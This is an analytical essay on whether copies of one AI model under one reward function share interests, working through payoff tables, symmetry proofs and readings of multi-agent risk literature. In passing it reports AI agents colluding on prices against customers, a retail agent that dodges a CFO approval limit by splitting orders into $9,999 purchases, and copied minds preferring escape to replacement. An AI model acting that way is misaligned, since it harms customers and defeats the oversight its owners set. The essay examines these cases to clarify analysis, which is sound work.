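# Identical reward functions and aligned interests in multi-agent AI analysis

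## What "same reward function" and "common interest" mean

A reward function is a rule that turns what happened into a number for an agent. In reinforcement learning, the training procedure adjusts an AI system so that this number tends to go up. Multi-agent analysis studies several such systems acting in one environment, and much of it depends on whether the agents' interests agree. When all the agents are copies of one system and the same reward function scores every copy, they sometimes have a common interest, but whether they do depends on whose results the function counts.

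A *model* here is a trained neural network. Its *weights* are the numbers, set by training, that determine how it responds to an input. An *instance* is one running copy of the model, with its own task and its own context (the text or observations in front of it). Copies are cheap because a developer can spread the cost of training over millions of instances, as *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of how groups of AI agents can fail, points out.

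Even agents with identical weights can behave differently. *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (2022) studies teams whose members share one strategy, and notes in passing that the members can still act differently because the strategy's instructions depend on each member's state.

### One prize, two rules

Suppose A and B are instances of the same model, and only one of them can win a prize. The reward function gives an instance 1 if it wins and 0 if it does not. Both instances run the same weights, and the same line of code scores them, but A's reward is highest when A wins and B's is highest when B wins, so they are rivals.

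If the rule instead gives each instance 1 when either of them ends up with the prize, A's reward no longer depends on which of the two wins, even though there is still one model and one line of code. Hammond and colleagues use the same two cases, an individual prize and a team prize, to distinguish symmetric preferences from identical ones.

(To say that an instance "wants" the prize is shorthand. It means that the instance's reward is higher when it has the prize. Whether the trained network pursues the prize is a further matter.)

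The first rule is a *self-regarding reward*, which counts only the outcome of the agent that receives it. The second is a *pooled reward*, which gives every agent the group's total or average. A similar distinction applies to goals. "That A or B wins" is an *agent-neutral goal* because it describes the same state of the world whoever holds it. "That I win" is an *agent-relative goal* because "I" refers to the holder, so the goal describes a different state of the world for each instance that holds it.

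In either case, the two instances rank *joint outcomes*, which are the combined results of both agents' actions, including what each agent gets. "A wins and B does not" is a joint outcome, but "somebody wins the prize" is too coarse because it doesn't specify who wins. An agent's *preference ordering* is its ranking of the joint outcomes from best to worst, and the agents' interests agree to the extent that their orderings do. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, a dictionary between game theory and reinforcement learning, notes that a standard graduate textbook treats the preference relation as basic and payoffs as a way of representing it.

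### How to read a payoff table

Suppose that each instance can either claim the prize at once or wait. If only one claims, it gets the prize. If both wait, the organisers toss a coin. If both claim, the organisers cancel the prize half of the time and toss a coin the other half, which leaves each instance a one-in-four chance. Under the self-regarding rule the expected rewards are these:

| | B waits | B claims |
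|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | ½, ½ | 0, 1 |
| **A claims** | 1, 0 | ¼, ¼ |

A's action picks the row and B's action picks the column. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's. Each column shows A's options for one of B's actions. If B waits, A gets ½ by waiting and 1 by claiming. If B claims, A gets 0 by waiting and ¼ by claiming. Claiming is better for A either way, and comparing B's payoffs along each row shows that it is better for B too. So both claim and get ¼ each, although they would have got ½ each if both had waited.

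This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. The textbook *Multiagent Systems* (Shoham and Leyton-Brown, 2009) defines the class by the order of four payoffs. From best to worst, these are the payoffs for claiming alone, waiting together, claiming together, and waiting alone. Their exact sizes matter little, and adding 100 to every payoff wouldn't change the dilemma.

The outcome in which both agents claim is the only *Nash equilibrium* in the table, meaning a set of choices from which no agent would gain by changing its own choice alone. It is also the only outcome off the *Pareto frontier*, the set of outcomes where no agent can do better without another doing worse. Pareto comparisons don't weigh one agent's gain against another's loss.

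This is a *symmetric game* because if the agents swap places, their payoffs swap too. The symmetry comes from the shared code, which gives the instances the same rule, and from their having the same position. Giving them different tasks may break it. Symmetry does not determine whether the agents' interests align.

Under the team rule, with the same prize and the same organisers, the table becomes:

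| | B waits | B claims |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **A claims** | 1, 1 | ½, ½ |

Each entry is the sum of the two numbers previously in that cell. Both claiming is no longer an equilibrium, because if one instance claims, the other does better by waiting.

### From common payoff to constant sum

The second table shows a *common-payoff game*, or team game, in which all agents receive the same payoff at every joint outcome. Shoham and Leyton-Brown give the example of two drivers who approach each other in a country without traffic rules. If both keep left or both keep right, each gets 1; otherwise each gets 0. Even if each driver's reward is self-regarding, covering only his own safety, the two have a common interest because a collision hurts both. Self-regarding rewards make agents rivals only when, in their environment, one agent's gain leaves the other worse off.

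*Constant-sum games* are at the far end. In these games, two agents' payoffs add up to the same total in every outcome, so whatever one gains, the other loses. The prize game becomes constant-sum if the organisers never cancel and always toss a coin when both claim. The payoffs in every cell then sum to 1, every outcome is on the Pareto frontier, and the two agents have nothing to cooperate about.

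When the cancellation is restored, the instances disagree about who should win but agree that both waiting is better than both claiming. This makes it a *mixed-motive game*, in which players agree on how to rank some joint outcomes and disagree on others. The reward function is word for word the same in the constant-sum and mixed-motive versions, which differ only in how the organisers handle a double claim.

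Most possible interactions mix common and conflicting interests. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, sort interactions along this same scale and look at the simplest kind, two players with two actions each. There are 144 such games, counting only how the players rank the outcomes, and the overwhelming majority contain some common interest. This count covers possible games, not deployed systems, though Dafoe and colleagues believe pure opposition is relatively rare in the real world as well. An analyst who notices that two copies are not a team should therefore be wary of treating them as enemies, which is usually wrong too.

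The inference from identical reward functions to common interests does have some support. Hammond and colleagues note that two humans rarely share exactly the same objectives (teammates both want to win, but each may also want to score the winning point), whereas developers can more easily give AI agents precisely the same goal. They think common-interest settings are most likely to arise where one person or organisation deploys several agents to solve a task jointly. Many copies of one model will work under that arrangement. But their common interest then comes from the joint task, so the analyst should check whether there is one.

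### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

The taxonomy in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* hangs its three kinds of failure on this scale.

*Miscoordination* occurs when agents that rank the joint outcomes alike fail to reach a good one. Under the team rule, A and B miscoordinate if each expects the other to wait and both claim. This can happen because a common payoff does not determine which of several good outcomes each agent aims for. Garrido-Merchán writes that a central planner can treat a common-payoff game as a single-agent problem over joint actions, but independent learners cannot, because that treatment leaves out which of the equally good joint actions each learner will pick.

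Hammond and colleagues produced the failure on purpose. They fine-tuned one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving conventions, where drivers pull to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian conventions, where the training data had drivers pull to the left. Although the two models' interests were not opposed, they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations when paired, compared with 2 of 40 for the base models without fine-tuning. GPT-3.5 is an old model, but both conditions used it, and the clash of conventions accounts for most of the difference.

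Hammond and colleagues use *conflict* to mean a mixed-motive interaction that ends off the Pareto frontier, where another outcome would have been better for some agent and worse for none. They note that this is broader than the everyday meaning, since an overfished lake counts even if nobody fights. It is also narrower in one respect. If A and B both claim the prize, that is conflict, but if A claims it and B waits, no conflict has occurred, even though B has lost and their interests were opposed, because no other outcome would have been better for B without being worse for A.

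*Collusion*, by contrast, depends on whether the people responsible wanted the agents to cooperate. For example, two instances that set prices for competing shops can cooperate very well by keeping prices high together, at the customers' expense. In the classic cases, such as markets, the agents have mixed motives, but Hammond and colleagues also allow for collusion between agents with complementary interests.

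Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to ease as AI systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about each other, while conflict and collusion may get worse with greater capability. The prize game shows why communication helps under the team rule but not under the self-regarding rule. Under the team rule, A can announce "I will claim" and B can rely on it, since A has nothing to gain from lying. Under the self-regarding rule, B has very little reason to believe A if it says it will wait, because A does better by claiming no matter what B does.

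### Three things "same reward" can name

Much of the trouble comes from the phrase "the agents have the same reward," which can mean several things. One is that the agents have the same *rule*, meaning that one function scores every instance. This is true in both the rival and team versions of the prize game, so a shared rule doesn't show whether the agents are rivals or teammates.

"Same reward function" can also mean that the instances receive the same *number*. If that holds at every joint outcome, the game is a common-payoff game and the interests do agree. (Common interest requires less than this. If A got 10 and B got 1 whenever either of them won, they would still rank every outcome alike.) Equal rewards at only some joint outcomes don't establish that interests agree. In the first table, A and B each have an expected reward of ½ when both wait and ¼ when both claim, and their expected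 rewards differ only when their actions differ. In any single round that has a winner, one instance gets 1 and the other gets 0. But copies of one model in matching situations may well act alike most of the time, so an analyst who looked only at each instance's average over many rounds would find the two averages close and could mistake two rivals for a team.

The phrase can also refer to the *goal* of the trained model, meaning what the network pursues after training. The reward function is part of the training setup, and a goal that fits the rewards in training need not be the one the designer had in mind. Suppose a developer trains the model alone, with no second contestant, and gives it a reward of 1 whenever it gets the prize. Training can't distinguish the goal "I get the prize" from the goal "the prize gets won", because both earn exactly the same rewards. If two copies are later put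 in the same contest, they will be teammates if the model learned the agent-neutral goal, "the prize gets won". If it learned the agent-relative goal, "I get the prize", perfect copying makes them rivals, because "I" refers to a different copy in each.

Kant made this point in *The Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), where he argues against making the desire for happiness a universal practical law on the ground that everybody has it. A universal law should bring harmony, he says, but this one would bring the reverse, because "the will of all has not one and the same object", and each person wants his own private welfare. He compares the result to the pledge of Francis I of France to the Emperor Charles V, "What my brother Charles wishes that I wish also". Both wanted Milan, so each could have signed that sentence and meant a joint outcome that the other ranked near the bottom. Kant grants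 that one person's selfish purposes may happen to accord with another's, as the two drivers' do, but he says a law can't be based on such an accident.

### The order of work

An analyst can use the following steps, in order, to assess the claim that some AI agents share an interest because they share a model and a reward.

1. *Read the claim.* Settle whether the writer means the rule, the number or the goal, and whether the writer infers a common interest from it at all. A writer who says that agents share a goal may mean exactly that and have good grounds.
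2. *Write out the reward.* Do it once for each agent, by name. "The winner gets 1" hides the problem. "A gets 1 if A wins; B gets 1 if B wins" shows it.
3. *Rank the joint outcomes* for each agent separately, with what everyone gets included, and compare the rankings. This is where the environment comes in, since one rule can yield a constant-sum game or a mixed-motive one.
4. *Check the training.* Find out whether each instance received its own result or the group's, and whether the training situations could have told an agent-relative goal from an agent-neutral one.
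5. *Test.* Put copies in a situation where an instance can gain at the group's expense. A situation in which its own gain and the group's coincide will not distinguish a team from a pair of rivals.
6. *Label the failure*, if there was one. The label has to come last because behaviour underdetermines it. A log that shows both instances claiming the prize is a record of miscoordination under the team rule and of conflict under the self-regarding one, and the log is the same in both cases.

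## How to read a claim that AI agents share a goal

A statement that some AI agents share a goal may be a finding, a stipulation or a loose paraphrase, and an analyst has to work out which. The error to look for is concluding that agents want the same outcomes because they run the same model, train under the same reward function or have identical motives. Eight texts on multi-agent risk, cooperation and copied minds contain less of this error than one might expect, although some of their sentences would mislead a reader who read them out of context.

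### Three sentences in one taxonomy

Hammond and colleagues use "the same goal" loosely in their overview and strictly elsewhere. In the overview, they define miscoordination as agents failing to cooperate "despite having the same goal", and conflict as the failure of agents with different goals. Read literally, these definitions would class a failure between two rivals for a single prize as miscoordination instead of conflict, because each rival's goal is worded the same way, "I win".

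In the chapter on miscoordination, Hammond and colleagues write that symmetric objectives are not enough, and that agents "must have *identical* preferences over outcomes". The words "over outcomes" matter most, because an outcome includes which agent got the prize.

The next paragraph contains the remark that a hurried reader is most likely to quote out of context, that AI agents "can more easily be given precisely the same goal". This is a claim about what developers can do, not a claim that copying a model gives the copies the same goal. The paragraph doesn't mention copies or shared weights. It opens with the remark that humans rarely share objectives "in this sense", meaning identical preferences, so "the same goal" has that meaning too. As support, Hammond and colleagues point out that much research on cooperation in AI looks only at common-interest settings, which shows that researchers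 can write down a common payoff but not that deployed agents have one.

Giving agents the same goal can be harder than giving them the same instruction. Elsewhere in the taxonomy, Hammond and colleagues imagine an AI assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later and cancel the rest. Suppose two people use copies of that assistant, and a developer instructs both copies to "get your user the best table". The copies will compete for the same tables. To give them the same goal in the strict sense, the developer would have to write an instruction that covers both users, and might well not want to, since each user expects the assistant to act on their behalf.

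When Hammond and colleagues discuss similar agents in their taxonomy, they don't treat the similarity as a common interest. In the chapter on miscoordination, they suggest that systems derived from one base model may find it easier to reason about one another. That would make copies more predictable to each other, which can help rivals as well as teammates. In the chapter on conflict, they note that AI agents may often meet others built on the same chatbot, and they discuss how such agents might reason in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. The dilemma exists only if the agents have different preferences despite being alike.

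They also treat common interest as a matter of degree. Two autonomous vehicles on one road count as having approximately identical goals, even if they belong to different people, because a collision would harm each of them far more than risky overtaking could benefit them. By that standard, two cars from competing manufacturers can have a stronger common interest than two copies of the same restaurant assistant.

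### What the summaries kept

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report*, the announcement that accompanied the taxonomy on 19 February 2025, defines miscoordination as "failure to cooperate despite shared goals" and conflict as failure "due to differing goals". These definitions omit the distinction between symmetric and identical preferences. The taxonomy's overview, which the announcement follows closely, omits it too, so somebody who reads only the opening pages of the full document will also miss it.

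"Shared" may be slightly less likely to mislead than "same". Two people who share a car have one car between them, while two people with the same car have two. A reader of "shared goals" may therefore correctly picture one goal that the agents hold jointly. I wouldn't rely much on this distinction, though, since many people use the two words interchangeably.

Lewis Hammond presented his and his colleagues' taxonomy in a talk in December 2023, more than a year before the full document came out, so the talk can't be a second case of the caveat being dropped. His wording is also better than the overview's. He asks "what sort of game are the agents playing?" and uses miscoordination only for "a common interest game", which excludes the two rivals.

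*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), a study of collusion between AI-run firms, summarizes the taxonomy in one sentence. It accurately calls the three failure modes "incentive-grounded" and avoids a possible misreading by omitting the phrase about the same goal, along with the caveat. The study's experimental design is more informative. Pairs of language models run competing firms that decide how much to produce, and three of the six pairings match a model with itself. The study still treats cooperation in those pairings as collusion rather than teamwork, because each firm seeks its own profit.

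### Sorting by payoff and sorting by owner

Dafoe and colleagues avoid the problem by defining common interest and conflict in terms of payoffs. Agents have pure common interest when any increase in one agent's payoff always comes with an increase in the others', and two agents are in pure conflict when an increase for one always comes with a decrease for the other. Neither definition depends on whether the agents are alike, such as whether they have the same builder or run the same model.

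The definitions give another reason not to treat copies as enemies. Dafoe and colleagues point out that with more than two players, it is mathematically impossible for everyone's payoffs to be negatively associated with everyone else's. A third player will typically give some pair a chance to cooperate, if only against the third. So if three copies each want the only prize, two of them may still gain by working together.

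Dafoe and colleagues make one claim of shared interest themselves, that a human and a machine have "pure common interest" when alignment succeeds. The claim holds because by alignment they mean that the machine's preferences are as the human intends. If a user wants to win a prize, an aligned assistant wants the user to win it, whereas a machine that had copied the user's motive, "I want to win", would want to win it itself.

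The claim also covers only one human and one machine. If two people with opposed interests each have an aligned assistant, the assistants' goals will be opposed too. Hammond and colleagues warn that aligning agents with different actors does not prevent conflict between the agents.

If a field has mostly studied opponents and teams with a common payoff, its readers may move too quickly from "these agents are not opponents" to "these agents are a team". Dafoe and colleagues used keywords to sort papers by the kind of interaction they studied, then looked at which papers cited which. Around 10–15% of the multi-agent citations in machine learning and reinforcement learning papers went to work on conflicting interests, compared with 2% in economics and 4% in other multi-agent research. The keywords were a rough proxy, and the count dates from 2020.

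A related mistake is to infer that agents share an interest because they have the same owner. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) say that an organisation's control over every agent in a system includes "aligned objectives". This sounds like common interest, but they also list mixed motives among their six main failure modes and say that these arise "even under unified governance".

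Their example is an invented retailer with two agents. The inventory agent's target is to keep products available, and the cash agent's is to keep cash from sitting in unsold stock. The inventory agent orders three months of buffer stock, so the cash agent delays the orders. The inventory agent then marks every order as critical. The cash agent responds by requiring the chief financial officer's approval for anything above $10,000, and the inventory agent splits its orders into purchases of $9,999. Both agents hit their targets while the company loses its bulk discounts and its profits. The agents have different targets, so this is not a case of identical rewards, but it shows why a single owner is not enough unless that owner scores the agents on their joint result.

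Reid and colleagues discuss shared models under a separate heading, and they expect agents that share a model to make the same mistakes. In another invented case, a shared model makes five agents worse at their common task of detecting fraud. The agents, all variants of one base model, miss the same new scheme, and their agreement makes the system look confident.

In the 2025 document, Reid and colleagues say that agents with mixed motives can exhibit "miscoordination", meaning that they settle on behaviour that is worse for the whole. A reader who applied Hammond and colleagues' definition to that sentence would conclude that the inventory agent and the cash agent have the same goal. Readers therefore can't tell from the word alone whether an author thinks that the agents' interests agree.

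*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), from the same group, instead sorts systems by who governs the agents. When one organisation governs them all, the interaction failures it lists are miscoordination, described as a problem "between cooperating agents", and errors that spread from agent to agent. It adds mixed motives to the risk factors only when several organisations are involved. A reader could easily infer that agents with one owner have the same interests, an inference the 2025 document had prevented.

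In its chapter on several organisations, the 2026 paper defines an "organisation" as any unit of governing authority, including a division or a single team, and states that interests can diverge between any of these. This covers the retailer if a different department runs each agent, but it leaves a substantial gap when one team deploys two copies of a sales agent and rewards each for its own sales. Because the team governs both copies, an analyst would look them up under single governance and find nothing about mixed motives.

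The omission could lead to the wrong fix. For miscoordination within one organisation, Reid and colleagues recommend structured handoffs, in which agents pass each other forms with fixed fields instead of free text. This is sensible advice when one agent has misunderstood another, but the inventory agent understood the cash agent. It would have filled in the form correctly, entering $9,999 as the amount.

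The 2026 document also cites a study of more than 350 language models by Kim and colleagues, who found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If different models make the same errors that often, two agents can give matching answers without being copies of one model, and the match is even weaker evidence that they want the same outcome.

### Copies with identical motives

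One would most expect to find the slide from identical reward functions to aligned interests in writing about copied minds. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, considers software that mimics a particular human brain closely enough to do that person's work. Anyone could copy such an emulation cheaply. Shulman argues that competition would favour superorganisms, which he defines as groups of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims.

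In his account of their advantages, he writes that copies with "stable identical motivations" "could coordinate to solve collective action problems" even without laws to make them do so. On its own, this is an argument that copies could cooperate because their motivations are identical.

The one obstacle Shulman sees at that point is that copies might change their values as their experiences diverge. He proposes that each copy consent to being deleted after a limited time and replaced by a fresh copy from the same saved state. This would keep the copies' motives identical, but those motives could still be selfish.

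Shulman shows elsewhere in the paper that he knows this. He says that self-concerned individuals would rather escape than be replaced by another copy. He also imagines a war in which the aggressor wins but loses 90% of its population to retaliation. For self-concerned emulations this is a disaster, because each faces a 90% chance of death. For a superorganism it is no worse than routine deletion and replacement, since new copies can soon fill the gap. Both populations can copy their members, so they must differ in what those members care about.

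Shulman's most useful caveat concerns an emulation, A, that creates two copies, B and C. If A cares only about its own future selves, its "copy-descendants", and not about its "copy-siblings", then it cares equally about B and C, because both descend from it. But B and C are siblings, so if they inherit A's motive unchanged, neither cares about the other. Identical motives therefore don't guarantee a common interest, and Shulman concludes that A would want to change its descendants so that B and C do care equally about one another.

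So Shulman's conclusion holds for emulations that already belong to a superorganism, and he gives separate reasons why there might be many of those. Emulations with suitable values may exist at the start, their owners or ancestors may strengthen those values psychologically, and a market that drives wages down to subsistence would let more productive lineages outbid self-concerned ones. Whether or not these reasons are right, none of them is that copies agree because they are copies. The only problem is that the sentence about identical motivations, which readers are most likely to repeat, leaves all this out.

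### How common the slide is

None of the eight texts argues outright that agents have a common interest because they share a model, a reward function or a motive. Five give readers grounds to reject that inference: the taxonomy by Hammond and colleagues, Hammond's talk, Dafoe and colleagues, the 2025 document by Reid and colleagues, and Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues. Of these, only the taxonomy warns against confusing symmetric objectives with identical preferences. In the other four, the grounds come from how they classify interactions or set up an experiment.

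The Cooperative AI Foundation's announcement, the 2026 document by Reid and colleagues, and Shulman's paper only make it easy for readers to infer shared goals from identical rewards or motivations. Shulman's paper is the hardest of the three to classify. A generous reader could put it in the other group because it defines superorganisms by their shared aims before mentioning identical motivations.

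Eight texts are too few to establish how common the error is, and these eight are not independent. Three come from the project that produced the taxonomy, and two come from the Gradient Institute, an Australian research group. The paper by Dafoe and colleagues shares three authors with the taxonomy, and the one by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues cites both the taxonomy and the Gradient Institute's earlier work. Most of these writers also think about incentives professionally, so the error may be more common in product documentation or informal argument, where nobody has to define a game.

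The sample also omits several taxonomies. *EAIR* (2026), a paper on agent systems in enterprises, cites one that derives fourteen failure modes from the annotated records of seven multi-agent frameworks, and another that lists fifteen risks of groups of generative agents. The sample has even less on copies, and Shulman is its only extended treatment of them. It does not include Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* or Richard Ngo's *AGI Safety from First Principles*, so the count is not evidence about those works either way. Before accusing a writer of the error, an analyst should check the surrounding pages for a definition, then quote the passage where the error occurs.

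### Three questions for any such sentence

An analyst can turn the first three steps of the order of work into questions about a single claim, such as the claim that the two restaurant assistants share a goal because they are copies of the same model and work under the same rule.

*What is the same?* Here it is the model and the rule, neither of which is an interest. A common owner, a common base model and a matching set of answers are not interests either, since a writer can establish all of them without learning what any agent would prefer. If the claim is that the agents have the same preferences, it may well be right, and the next two questions test it.

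Agents can follow the same rule but have different goals if the rule refers to a different person for each agent. Both copies of the assistant follow the rule "get your user the best table", but once the names are written in, one is to get Ana the best table and the other is to get Ben the best table. The same check applies to Shulman's emulations, because "my descendants" refers to different individuals when B thinks it and when C does.

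Whether two agents share a goal depends on which outcomes they are ranking. Ana's and Ben's assistants would both put "the user gets a good table" at the top, so that outcome is too coarse to show whether their goals differ. The list has to include "Ana gets the last table and Ben gets none" and the reverse. It should also include only outcomes that can happen in the setting the claim is about. On a quiet Tuesday, when every restaurant has room, neither assistant can gain at the other's expense, and the claim that they share a goal does little harm. On Valentine's Day, when one table is left, the claim is false because each assistant ranks its own user getting that table higher.

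## Writing out whose outcomes the reward function counts

An analyst can write names into any reward function, as with Ana's and Ben's assistants, and then use a little algebra to find when two agents that share the function can disagree.

Agents A and B can have the same reward function whether it scores each agent's own outcome or their joint outcome. With a self-regarding function *r*, A receives *r*(A's outcome) and B receives *r*(B's outcome). With a function *R* that scores the joint outcome, both receive the same number, *R*(joint outcome).

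The two cases produce different payoff tables. A's rewards form a square, *M*, with A's actions down the side and B's across the top, so *M*(claim, wait) is A's reward when A claims the prize and B waits. If both agents receive *R*, B's rewards form an identical square. If each receives *r* and they are in matching positions, B's reward when A claims and B waits is what A would get by waiting while B claimed, which is *M*(wait, claim). B's square is therefore the *transpose* of *M*, meaning *M* flipped over its main diagonal. In the prize game with the self-regarding rule, A's square has ½ and 0 in the top row and 1 and ¼ in the bottom row. B's has ½ and 1 in the top row and 0 and ¼ in the bottom row.

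*Satisficing Paths and Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games* (Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel, 2021) sets three conditions for a symmetric game: the agents have the same actions available, the environment responds to which actions the agents take regardless of who takes them, and permuting the actions permutes the agents' costs in the same way. A shared reward function helps with only the third condition, so it isn't enough to make a game symmetric.

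Shared code makes symmetry more likely. *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* includes cases where the agents differ and their environment favours some positions over others. If each agent is equally likely to land in each position, the game of choosing a plan beforehand is still symmetric. The paper predicts that this will be common where AI systems use the same source code or learned parameters. It assumes separately that the agents have a common payoff.

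Their example of two self-driving taxis shows why symmetry has to be a separate assumption. One group of passengers needs to go home and another needs to go to work, and the team's payoff is the number of groups delivered. If Auto has a permit only for the work entrance and Mobile only for the home entrance, sending Auto to work and Mobile home earns 2, while the reverse earns 0. Both taxis always receive the same payoff, so this is a common-payoff game, but it isn't symmetric. If both taxis have both permits, either assignment earns 2 and the game is also symmetric. The prize game under the self-regarding rule is symmetric but not common-payoff.

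### The transpose argument

If a game is both symmetric and common-payoff, B's payoff matrix equals both *M* and the transpose of *M*, so *M* must equal its own transpose. When each player has two actions, this only requires *M*(claim, wait) to equal *M*(wait, claim).

When one agent claims and the other waits, the agent that claims gets one of these entries, *x*, and the agent that waits gets the other, *y*. If *x* is larger, each agent prefers the outcome where it claims alone. If *y* is larger, each prefers the outcome where the other claims alone. So whenever the entries differ, A and B rank these two outcomes in opposite order, and the game cannot be common-payoff.

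In general, agents can have a common interest without equal rewards, but in a symmetric game they cannot. If the two agents rank every outcome alike, no such pair of entries can differ, so *M* equals its transpose and the agents receive equal rewards everywhere. The argument applies to each pair of actions separately, so it holds for any number of actions. It also holds for any two members of a larger group, as long as swapping them leaves the game unchanged.

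A self-regarding reward can still pass, as it does for the two drivers on a road without rules. If they choose different sides, each gets 0 no matter which of them keeps left, so the two entries are equal. Disagreement about mismatched outcomes also has no practical effect unless those outcomes are possible. Two copies that could never act differently would only reach the diagonal of the square, where a symmetric game gives both the same reward.

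Yongacoglu and colleagues study *independent learners*, agents that adjust their behaviour without seeing what the others did. Earlier proofs that such learners settle into an equilibrium relied on the structure of teams and their generalisations, or of two-player zero-sum games. They knew of no algorithm with a proven guarantee for symmetric games with any number of players, so they supplied one. The proofs for teams did not already cover these games because agents with identical scoring are not necessarily a team.

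Developers sometimes want rewards to be only partly shared. Suppose each agent receives its own result plus a fraction α of the other's. A's reward is then *x* + α*y* for claiming alone and *y* + α*x* for waiting alone. The difference is (1 − α)(*x* − *y*), which reaches zero only when α is 1 and the reward is fully pooled. When α is ½, each instance still gets more reward from winning than from letting the other win, but the sharing can change behaviour. In the prize game, if one instance claims, the other now gets ½ by waiting and ⅜ by claiming, so both claiming is no longer an equilibrium.

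### The swap test

The same argument works without algebra. We can swap the two agents in an outcome where they do or get different things, and check whether either agent's reward changes. For example, "A wins and B does not" becomes "B wins and A does not". This swap changes both agents' rewards under the self-regarding rule and neither agent's reward under the team rule. An outcome where both agents do the same thing and get the same result can't distinguish the two rules, because swapping the agents changes nothing.

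The test is exact in a symmetric game. If either agent cares about a swap, the two have opposite preferences about it, and if neither cares about any swap, they are a team. When the agents' positions differ, the test can indicate a conflict that doesn't exist or miss one that does.

The taxis that hold different permits can easily produce a false alarm. Exchanging their destinations cuts the payoff from 2 to 0, so the exchange matters to both taxis, but both prefer the original destinations. Asking which of the two outcomes each agent prefers avoids this mistake.

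A missed conflict of interest is harder to spot. Suppose Ana and Ben plan to dine together, but Ana prefers Thai food and Ben prefers Italian. Dinner happens only if their assistants book the same restaurant, and both assistants are scored by the rule "get your user the dinner they would enjoy most". If both book the Thai restaurant, swapping their bookings changes nothing. If they book different restaurants, there is no dinner with or without a swap. No swap affects either user, yet the assistants disagree about where to eat because their users' tastes break the symmetry. Here the analyst has to compare the assistants' full rankings of the outcomes.

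### One theory, different aims

These two sorts of reward correspond to a distinction that philosophers had already drawn between two sorts of moral aims and reasons. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, considers the Self-interest Theory, which gives each person one supremely rational aim: "that his life go, for him, as well as possible". Parfit calls theories of this kind *agent-relative* because they give you and me different aims even if we both accept the same theory. He calls Consequentialism *agent-neutral* because it gives everyone the same ultimate moral aim, that outcomes be as good as possible.

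An agent-relative aim need not be selfish. Parfit contrasts the aim that there be less deception in the world with the aim of not deceiving anyone oneself. Two AI instances that each aimed never to deceive would have the second kind of aim, and neither would tell one lie to stop the other from telling five.

Parfit also describes how each kind of theory can fail. Suppose two people share the aim of making the outcome best, and each chooses among three acts. If both do act 1, the outcome is third-best, and neither can improve it by changing alone. If one does act 2 and the other does act 3, the outcome is as good as possible. Both people can therefore follow their theory perfectly and still end up with the third-best outcome. He calls the theory indeterminate in this case, since it directs them neither towards the best outcome nor away from it.

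Now suppose that a theory gives the two people different aims, that each can either promote his own aim or do more for the other's, and that neither choice affects the other. This has the structure of the prize game under the self-regarding rule, and both aims suffer when each person promotes his own. Parfit calls such a theory *directly collectively self-defeating*. The contrast between his two cases anticipates the one that Hammond and colleagues draw between miscoordination and conflict. (The condition that neither choice affects the other deserves attention with copies, whose choices may be linked.)

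Thomas Nagel had made a similar distinction in 1970, calling the two kinds of reason "subjective" and "objective", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* recounts. His test is to write the reason as a general principle about any person *p* and check whether *p* appears in the condition. The reason is agent-relative if *p* does, as in "If an act will make *p*'s friend happy, *p* has reason to promote it", and agent-neutral otherwise, as in "If an act will make someone happy, *p* has reason to promote it".

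We can apply this to a reward function by writing it in the form "for every agent *p*, *p* receives 1 if …" and checking whether *p* appears after the "if". The *p* before the "if" doesn't count, because it only names the recipient, and every reward has one. The encyclopedia entry makes a similar exception for reasons, since every reason refers trivially to its holder as someone who could perform the act.

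A reward function can mention *p* after the "if" and still reward two agents for the same outcome. For example, "*p* receives 1 if *p*'s team wins" is agent-relative in form, but for two teammates "*p*'s team" is the same team. The analyst has to check whether the phrase containing *p* refers to the same thing for both agents.

The entry also warns that philosophers have drawn the distinction in several incompatible ways, and an objection to one of them applies to reward functions too. On that version, a reason is agent-relative if stating it in full requires a pronoun that refers back to its holder. But suppose a beer would make a man with the initials MR happy. He would call this "the fact that it would make me happy", and someone else could state what is arguably the same fact by replacing "me" with "MR". Writing names into a reward can hide agent-relativity in the same way. "A gets 1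 if A wins" contains no pronoun, and read alone it describes a goal that B could also hold. The agent-relativity appears only when that line is read beside "B gets 1 if B wins" or beside the general rule, so it is safest to write down all three.

Conversely, agents with different instructions don't necessarily have different aims. Parfit points out that two people with a common aim may be in different causal situations, so one can promote it by an act that the other can't perform. Auto should drive to work and Mobile should drive home, but both instructions serve the same payoff.

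### How two identical minds can want the same thing and be rivals

It may still seem odd that two networks with identical weights and matching contexts could have different goals, when nothing inside them differs. Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, offers an account on which they needn't. (The Latin terms separate attitudes about how the world is from attitudes about oneself.)

Lewis describes Heimson, a madman who believes that he is David Hume. Hume also believed that he was Hume. Heimson's head may match Hume's in every way that bears on this belief, and Lewis concludes that the two men believe the same thing. Yet Hume is right and Heimson is wrong. They live in the same world, so no statement about the world could be true for one man and false for the other. Lewis solves this by proposing that each man believes a *property*, being Hume, which he ascribes to himself and which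 only Hume has.

He extends this to desire. Someone who wants to be wealthy wants to have a property that some inhabitants of the world have and others lack. By the same reasoning, A and B can have exactly the same desire, to have the property of holding the prize, and still be rivals because only one of them can hold it.

Lewis also describes two gods who know exactly which world they inhabit and want it to be just as it is. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither cares much which of the two he is, so they pass the swap test described above. Lewis writes that if one of them came to want the tallest mountain for himself, he would want more than he does now, but he would still want the same world.

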